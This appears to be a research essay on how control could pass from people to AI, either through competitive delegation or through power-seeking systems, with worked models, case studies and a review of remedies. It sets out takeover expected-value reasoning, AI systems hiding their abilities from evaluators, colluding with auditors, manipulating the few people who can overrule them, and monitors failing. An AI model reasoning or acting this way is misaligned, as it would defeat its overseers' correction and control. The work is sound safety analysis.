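Mohseni's variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, without having to foresee this. If they hoard out of fixed habit, they pass the behavioural test only weakly, because you can predict that they will keep what they have but not that they will find another way if someone blocks the usual one. The function test gives the clearest result in the table, except for the first variant to hoard. It had no hoarding ancestors, so its habit had no function, although it behaved exactly like its descendants. An inspector who used this test would have to study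 a system's ancestry as well as the system.

The variants aren't a group agent, because they have no shared procedure for forming judgements. Whether they form an optimising system depends on who is watching them. Suppose again that aligned variants leave people 25 per cent of their resources and that monitors catch 90 per cent of misaligned variants, but now confiscate half of what those variants hold. The expected penalty is 45 per cent, so misaligned variants die out. But if the monitors come from the AI population, fewer of them do their job as misalignment spreads. With a share *z* of variants misaligned, the expected penalty falls to 0.45 × (1 − *z*), and misaligned variants spread once this is below 0.25. The tipping point is

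*z* = 1 − 0.25/0.45,

or about 44 per cent.

Above that point, the population moves towards complete misalignment and recovers from fairly large disturbances. If 80 per cent of the variants are misaligned and people reduce the share to 50 per cent, the share rises again, but if they reduce it to 40 per cent, it falls to zero. This matches Flint's definition, except that the population has two possible targets, and its starting point determines which one it reaches.

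A company that buys out its rivals easily passes most of the tests for power-seeking. This is hardly alarming, since many companies seek power and their owners want them to. Nor does it show that the company's AI seeks anything, since the AI might only draft the contracts. But as managers hand over more of the company's forecasting and decision-making to AI, it becomes harder to distinguish the company's power-seeking from the AI's. If an AI system forms nearly all the company's judgements and carries out its plans, the company's plan to expand is also the AI system's plan, even if the owners approve of it.

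The market is the hardest case. It has no model of the future and no procedure for reaching a judgement, so it is neither a planner nor a group agent. Nor does this route lead to AI control because earlier routes that gave AI more power were copied more. But a market might pass the behavioural test, because you can sometimes predict where competition will lead without knowing which company will move first. Dennett would accept a goal as an explanation if it helped us make better predictions, though here we may be able to predict just as much from the owners' incentives.

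The market is an optimising system only if it returns to its course after a disturbance. In the shipping example, an owner who goes back to human managers loses customers to the other owners, and the route as a whole continues as before. In a real industry where companies can fall well behind their rivals and still survive, several owners could refuse to delegate for years, and nothing would push the industry back on course.

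If the market counts as a power-seeker, it is an unusual one, because the power goes to the AI systems, which didn't seek it. With the hotel system or an ambitious politician, the one seeking power is also the one who gets it. Chin and colleagues say a group can be in control only if it can set goals. The market doesn't set any, so by their definition the owners have lost control of how the route works, but the market hasn't gained it.

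### Invisible hands

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described how power can become concentrated without anyone planning it. In his account, people without a government pay private agencies to protect them. When clients of different agencies quarrel, the stronger agency tends to win, so the weaker agency's clients have reason to switch. Eventually one agency dominates the territory and works much like a state.

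Nozick called this an invisible-hand explanation, one that shows how something that looks designed could arise without anybody intending it. Some of these explanations involve a filter that removes whatever lacks a certain feature, as bankruptcy would remove companies that don't delegate. Others involve an equilibrium, in which each participant adjusts to its surroundings and so changes the surroundings of the others, as when shipping owners copy one another.

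In Nozick's story, each agency wants clients and may want to be bigger than its neighbours, but nobody intends one agency to rule the whole territory. Likewise, every shipping owner seeks a larger share of the market, so power-seeking in the ordinary sense is common on the route. But no owner seeks a route that AI systems run and no person can change.

An invisible-hand explanation also shows only that a result could come about without intent. Nozick contrasts it with a hidden-hand explanation, in which facts that seem unconnected turn out to be the result of somebody's plan. If AI systems came to run an industry, either explanation might be true, and a record of which companies grew fastest wouldn't show which one was.

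### The case for a wide definition

People who favour a wide definition can point out that the owners end up in the same position whether or not their loss of control was planned. The hotel owners can't take back control because the AI system stops them. Nothing planned the shipping owners' loss of control, but they still can't take it back because they would go bankrupt.

Interfering with a single participant also fails in both cases. If the hotel owners shut down one copy of the system, other copies continue, and if one shipping company shuts down its system, its rivals take its customers. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch bases an optional definition of agency partly on this kind of robustness. Under that definition, a process counts as an agent if its boundary cuts across those of the agents it runs on, and if it tends to keep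 working when someone interferes with one of them. The shipping race arguably qualifies. Its boundary cuts across the owners because it includes what they do as competitors but leaves out their wish to stop competing.

Critch nevertheless advises readers not to use the definition, and he declines to call such processes agents because the label would cause more confusion than it is worth. He puts "care" in quotation marks when he writes that competitive pressure doesn't "care" whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. He sees agent-based and process-based accounts as complementary, like chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. On this view, people can take the process seriously without deciding whether it seeks anything.

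Another argument for a wide definition is that planning has no sharp boundary. Carlsmith contrasts planning a trip with pulling your hand off a hot stove, but adds that all complex thought consists of many simpler steps, some of them much like reflexes. He also doesn't assume that people can easily tell whether a system is planning. A regulator who had to prove that an AI system plans ahead might not act until the system had already used its power. This is a good reason not to make planning the only test, but a weaker reason to include markets, because a regulator can examine how an AI system behaves without deciding whether the whole industry has a goal.

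### The case for a narrow definition

Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because he thinks other failures are easier to contain. A system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people step in. Uuk and colleagues have a similar reason for studying only power-seeking AI. They say it is much harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that is merely unpredictable.

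This reasoning works well for a single faulty system, but less well for the shipping companies. Their systems wouldn't resist correction, but any owner who tried to correct them would still lose out to competitors. Carlsmith finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct such a problem. The shipping owners might notice it but be unable to agree on what to do.

The better argument for a narrow definition is that planners and selection processes respond differently to attempts to stop them. Suppose a government announces that inspectors will arrive in a month and shut down any AI system that has too much control. The hotel system can move its money and hide its copies before they come. Selection can favour systems that pass inspections only after inspectors have removed some that failed, so it can't prepare systems for the first inspection.

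In Mohseni's model, a system that can plan may have reason to hide its abilities from evaluators. Suppose people would halt a highly capable system if they recognised it, and such systems are fairly rare. If evaluators detect concealment with probability η and being allowed to continue is worth V to the system, hiding its abilities is worthwhile if it gives up less than (1 − η)V to do so. With V at 100 and a 60 per cent chance of detection, that threshold is 40. The same is true of aligned systems if they value continuing, so concealment wouldn't prove misalignment. A market can't conceal itself in this way, because it has no abilities to hide and doesn't anticipate what inspectors will conclude.

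Selection can still produce deception. Cuckoos lay eggs that resemble those of the birds they exploit, although no cuckoo designed the pattern. An AI lineage could come to look safe in tests because developers kept dropping versions that looked unsafe. But the deception would be a trait of the AI systems, not of the market that selected them. It would also tend to fail against a new kind of test, at least until further selection had adapted the lineage to it, whereas a planner that recognised the new test could adapt straight away.

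Markets look ahead because their members do, which is why share prices can fall on the day a government proposes a tax. In the case that matters here, though, the members don't want the result of their competition. Shipping owners who all wished the race would end might welcome a rule that bound everyone and help to enforce it, whereas the hotel system would oppose any rule that threatened its control. Calling both power-seeking would hide the difference that matters most to someone trying to stop them.

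A very wide definition would also include too much to be useful. Under Flint's definition, anything that reliably moved wealth towards a few people, even an inheritance law, would be seeking power for them. It seems better to reserve "power-seeking" for systems that adjust their behaviour to gain or keep power when something gets in the way, whether by planning or from learned habit. Control that arises by selection would then usually not count, unless selection had produced such systems. This is no reason to worry about it less, because people can lose control of a system even if it never tried to gain power.

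### What the EU Code of Practice covers

The definition matters when safety assessors use power-seeking to decide what to look for. A developer could test a model for signs that it wants power, find none, and release it into an industry where competition would soon put it in charge.

The European Union's Code of Practice influences what developers look for. It is voluntary, but companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. Three weeks later, it sent developers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways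 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists loss of control among four risks that signatories must always assess. It defines loss of control narrowly, in terms of people's control over a model, and gives power-seeking behaviour as one possible source of the risk. It also lists power-seeking among the tendencies a model might have, next to harmful resistance to changes in its goals. The glossary defines deception but not power-seeking, so developers have to choose a meaning themselves. Whichever they choose, they will be looking for a property of a model, which a market or a shipping company can't have.

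Besides those four risks, signatories to the Code must look for other systemic risks that could stem from their models. The examples they have to draw on include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and "risks from concentration of power". Possible sources of risk include the level of human oversight, the number of businesses that use a model, and the model's interactions with other AI. Developers can use market analyses and forecasts of general trends as evidence. A developer could therefore decide that an industry's growing dependence on its model was a systemic risk, and the Code would then require it to analyse that risk.

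A developer could also comply with the Code and still miss the problem. The risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the developer assesses it one model at a time. Suppose ten developers each supply a tenth of the shipping companies. Each could accurately report that withdrawing its model would make little difference, because customers would switch to the other nine. No developer would report that the industry could no longer operate without AI. The Code's responses to an unacceptable risk include restricting or withdrawing a model, but this would be ineffective because customers would switch to another one.

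The shipping companies have no duties under the safety chapter, because it applies only to developers of the most advanced models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed this meant about 5 to 15 companies. Other parts of the AI Act deal with human oversight of AI in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, but setting freight prices isn't listed.

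Some researchers already take a broader view of the risk. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes both AI systems that rapidly copy themselves beyond their developers' control and gradual disempowerment. The AI Office is better placed than any one developer to look for the gradual kind, because it receives reports from all of them and could compare how much each industry relies on their models. But in July 2025 the experts who led the drafting warned that nobody at the Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI and considering what they meant for its work, and they recommended a foresight unit to do this. Unless that unit also studied the companies that use AI, it could still miss an industry that could no longer do without AI.

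## How the two routes combine and how to tell them apart

If regulators found a company whose managers no longer made any decisions, they would have to work out why. The managers might have stopped checking the AI system's work in order to keep up with rivals, or the system might have been deceiving them. Both can happen in the same company, which may then need more than one remedy.

### Christiano's two endings

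In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes a catastrophe with a slow part and a sudden part. The slow part, "going out with a whimper", comes from pursuing what people can measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them find out what is true. Machine learning widens the gap between measurable targets and what people want because it can try a huge number of strategies for any target that can be scored. When the results go wrong, people improve the targets, but AI takes over that job too as the economy gets more complicated. Investors still own profitable companies, though their advisers may only be convincing them that their money is having an effect. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

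The sudden part, "going out with a bang", comes from AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce these systems. Instrumental convergence is one reason to expect many of them. But training changes systems gradually, so it might give them roughly the right goals before they were capable enough to benefit from pretending to have them. The influence-seeking systems would be useful until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. After that, they would have less reason to behave well, and a war or a cyberattack could set off the collapse.

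The slow and sudden parts can occur in the same scenario, because the slow part produces the automated companies, police forces and armies that make the sudden part possible. Christiano also doesn't sharply distinguish a system whose target no longer matches what people want from one that was never pursuing the target. In a short summary of the essay, Sam Clarke says he thinks a combination is more likely than either outcome alone.

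Neither part quite matches the shipping companies, because Christiano was describing what happens if nobody solves alignment. Even in the slow part, the systems pursue their targets and not what people intend. Christiano's 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, gives competition a larger role. AI runs factories, warehouses and shipping. Early on, a factory's system colludes with its auditors to produce impressive results, and people respond by auditing the auditors and adding more sensors. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Eventually, nobody understands the checks. The machines, still pursuing only their targets, then take control by force. They seize the sensors and stop anyone who tries to intervene, because that guarantees good reports.

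### Three ways the routes combine

Competition can lead people to give AI systems power that a misaligned system later uses. In a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People may create this state by giving AI more permissions to keep up with competitors, or an AI system may get the access by itself. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger the loss of control, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger entirely.

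Stix and colleagues think it implausible that a society in this state would never lose control. That is hard to dispute over an unlimited time, but the risk over a fixed period depends on the yearly chance of a trigger, which they don't estimate. If that chance is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one trigger in 50 years is about 39 per cent. If it is 0.01 per cent, the 50-year chance is about half of one per cent.

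Handing over power can also change how a misaligned system behaves. Suppose a system values continued cooperation at 30, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If a takeover has a 20 per cent chance of success, its expected value is only 20, so the system cooperates. Once competition has given the system enough authority to raise that chance to 40 per cent, the expected value is 40, and a takeover becomes the better option even though the system's goals haven't changed. Years of good behaviour would have given its owners very little evidence of what it would do now.

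In other cases, competition weakens the checks that would have stopped a seizure. Suppose a harmful action must pass four independent checks, each of which misses one in five. Only one harmful action in 625 gets through. If every team saves a little time, so that each check misses two in five, one in 39 gets through, though nobody decided to take a much larger risk. If the original four checks all ran on the same AI model and missed the same things, the result would be even worse, with one in five getting through.

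Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for this kind of erosion at a generic AI developer that uses coding agents internally. Working from public documents, they found that code review assesses each change separately, so many small changes may loosen the rules without anyone noticing their combined effect. They also found a named authority who could expand a model's use before an audit but none who could restrict it, though developers may have one without saying so publicly. The analysis doesn't show that competition caused these gaps, but a company in a hurry has more reason to leave them open.

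Competition makes such erosion worse but isn't essential to the danger. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with a listener that people are more likely to understand AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into deploying each one. But Christiano thought some risk would remain if almost any one of the factors in the talk were removed.

Finally, power-seeking systems can spread because they make themselves useful. In Hendrycks's account, selfish traits spread whether or not a system intends it, but an influence-seeker of the kind Christiano describes can work out that good service will bring it authority. If owners give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Competition then spreads these systems, since rivals copy whatever works. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic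 Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch quotes an example from the research group AI Impacts, which the group sums up as "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". This outcome requires both a misaligned system and an owner willing to profit from it.

### Three questions about a logistics company

A logistics company has 40 warehouses. An AI system chooses its routes, hires its staff and signs its contracts, and managers may overrule any decision. Five years ago, they overruled 300 decisions in every 10,000. Now they overrule six, and they could no longer say which of the rest were wrong. Three questions help to establish how the company got here:

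- Would control still have passed to AI if every system were obedient?
- Would it still have passed if rivals had agreed to stop competing on delegation?
- Would AI still hold control if the owners switched this one system off?

"Obedient" has to mean doing what people intend, not just meeting the target they set. Otherwise, the systems in Christiano's slow ending would count as obedient.

The answers depend on what happened inside the company, and the same record of overruled decisions fits at least five histories.

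| What happened | Yes if every system is obedient? | Yes if rivals agree to stop? | Yes if owners switch this system off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers stopped checking to keep up with rivals | Yes | No | Yes, through a replacement or through rivals' AI |
| The system deceives managers who have plenty of time to check | No | Yes | No, unless it has copies or allies |
| Managers dropped one of two reviews to keep up, and the system hides what that review would have caught | No | No | Depends on the replacement |
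| Managers stopped checking to keep up, but the system would have deceived them anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managers stopped checking because it wasn't worth the effort | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the system could deceive managers only because they had dropped a review, either an obedient system or an agreement among rivals to keep the review would have kept people in control. If competition and deception would each have been enough to cause the loss of control, solving one problem leaves the other, so the owners need both remedies. Asking only which route was the real cause is therefore a mistake.

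The last two rows have the same answers, but the cases would differ if the systems were obedient and there were no race. The managers in the fourth row would still be checking the system's work. Those in the fifth would have stopped anyway, as a monopoly's managers might, because the system rarely made mistakes and checking was dull, so neither alignment nor an agreement between rivals would help them much.

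If people regain control after switching a system off, that system was holding it. If they don't, competition may be the reason, but other misaligned systems could also take over the work, much as shared projects outlasted some of the agents in OpenAI's July incident. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) discusses how competition and influence-seeking within institutions could disempower people who can still shut their AI down.

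Owners can only approximate answers to these questions, because nobody can rerun the company's history. They could compare the company with one in a protected market, where slow decisions do little harm to the business. If managers there still often overrule the same AI model, competition probably explains much of why managers at this company don't. The owners could also let people run one warehouse for a month. Even if the AI cooperated, that wouldn't prove it would accept losing control of all 40, because a system that planned ahead might cooperate with such a small experiment.

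### What each route looks like early on

An AI system seeking control may conceal its actions, resist correction or acquire access that its task doesn't need. Chin and colleagues cite seven indicators of loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation, and drift in a model or its behaviour. All seven concern AI systems, so someone checking only for them would miss what happened to the shipping companies.

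Evidence of the competitive route is more likely to be in company records, which would show managers overruling the system less, training for human staff disappearing, and a return to human decisions becoming more expensive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in armed forces such changes may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority, and suggests tracking them over time with methods like those used in forecasting. That requires a record from before the change, which few organisations are likely to have.

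A fall in overrides can also mean either that the system makes fewer errors or that managers catch a smaller share of them. At the logistics company, the system might once have made 500 errors in every 10,000 decisions, of which managers caught 60 per cent and so overruled 300 decisions. They would now overrule only six if the system made 10 errors and they still caught 60 per cent, or if it made 200 and they caught 3 per cent. The owners could find out which by planting 100 errors and counting how many the managers catch.

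Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight either. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval more often than new users did, but interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have changed how they supervised it. This works for someone who is watching the agent and understands code, but a manager who sees only a monthly summary has little opportunity to interrupt.

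The owners can learn more from the cost of reversal by splitting it up. Suppose the company would lose 40 per cent of its revenue if it alone returned to human decisions, but only 10 per cent if all its rivals did the same. Competition then accounts for 30 of the 40 points, and lost skills or awkward contracts account for the other 10. If the AI system had written those contracts to make itself hard to replace, the 10 points would deserve more attention than a loss of that size normally would.

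*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", the point after which institutions can no longer rebuild human expertise by normal means. Where that point lies is an open question, but it probably comes sooner for a company acting alone than for a whole industry. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that dependence on AI doesn't always lead to disempowerment.

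The signs of the two routes overlap most when managers keep the right to overrule a system but never use it. Competition can produce this, and Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a single goal-directed system with good intentions can too. A system that values people's welfare can't achieve its goal by getting rid of them, but it might still gain by manipulating the few who can overrule it. If it serves a million people equally and ten of them can overrule it, ruining all ten lives would reduce total welfare by only 0.001 per cent. If freedom from interference let the system raise that total by 0.1 per cent, the gain would be a hundred times the loss.

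The argument assumes that the system is certain of its goal and expects no benefit from being corrected. A system that thought the managers might catch its mistakes would have a reason to keep them independent. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common such certainty is. Still, the argument shows why politeness, helpfulness and a declining number of overrides don't rule out manipulation.

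The pattern of missed errors would help to tell the explanations apart. If managers miss all kinds of errors equally, they are probably tired or out of practice. If they mainly miss errors that widen the system's authority, manipulation becomes more likely, though selection could also have favoured systems that behave this way. If managers at every company in the industry get worse at catching errors, that suggests competition, unless the companies all use the same model.

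### Which remedies act on which route

Few remedies help much against both routes. Alignment and monitoring target AI systems, while agreements, taxes and ownership rules target the incentives and institutions around them.

| Remedy | If competition shifted control | If an AI system seized control |
|---|---|---|
| Better alignment | Little direct help, and delegation may speed up | Removes the cause |
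| Monitoring and limits on access | Helps only if people keep the ability to take over | Helps while the monitors can keep up |
| An agreement to limit delegation | Removes much of the pressure if companies comply | Buys time and leaves the system with less power |
| A tax on automation | Reduces the gain from delegating | Little direct help |
| Ownership rules | Can keep income with people, but not decisions | Limit what AI can legally hold, if somebody enforces them |

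Many disasters could be prevented in more than one way. Critch imagines two countries whose automated systems retaliate massively against any apparent attack, until one system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. More reliable attack detectors would make this less likely, and so would ending the stand-off in which each country deters the other by threatening annihilation. Calling the war an accident draws attention to the detectors, but the stand-off would still be just as much a cause.

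Some remedies for one route make the other worse. More trustworthy AI is the clearest example, because people delegate more to systems they trust. If better alignment halved the chance that any one decision went badly wrong, but companies then delegated three times as many decisions, the expected number of failures would rise by 50%. Even if failures fell, people would be handing over decisions faster and losing practice at making them. This is no argument against alignment, which could also provide the honest advisers Davidson hopes for, but it makes limits on delegation more important as the systems improve.

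Monitoring has a similar problem. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system, and says these efforts work only while the monitors understand more than the systems they watch. Once people can't keep up, they have to hand the monitoring to AI, which gives AI one more important job. If the AI monitors come from the same training process as the systems they watch, they may also seek influence.

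Formal rights to object can also backfire. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that a register where people can contest AI decisions may speed up delegation, because it makes the institution look accountable even if almost no challenge succeeds. This is a prediction about a world with much more capable AI, not a finding. An appeals process that did overturn bad decisions would help guard against both routes. Observers could tell which kind of process an institution had by checking what share of challenges succeed and who judges them.

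Measures that limit competition can also make a seizure easier. Rivals might find it simplest to end their race by all adopting one approved AI system whose settings none of them could change alone. The pressure to delegate more would fall, but if that system were misaligned, it would be running the whole industry. Splitting the work among many suppliers reduces that danger but can restart the race. An agreement that limited which decisions AI could make, but let companies choose different systems, would avoid some of this tradeoff, though inspectors would have more systems to understand.

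Owners who don't know which route they are on can still keep it easy to return control to people. The logistics company could have people run one of its 40 warehouses for one week in every four. If output there fell by 40 per cent during those weeks, the company would lose about a quarter of one per cent of its total output, but it would keep a team that could take over more warehouses. If the AI system tried to prevent or sabotage the exercise, that would be evidence of deliberate seizure. A rival that skipped the exercise would save money, so in a business with thin margins the practice might survive only if a regulator required it of every company.
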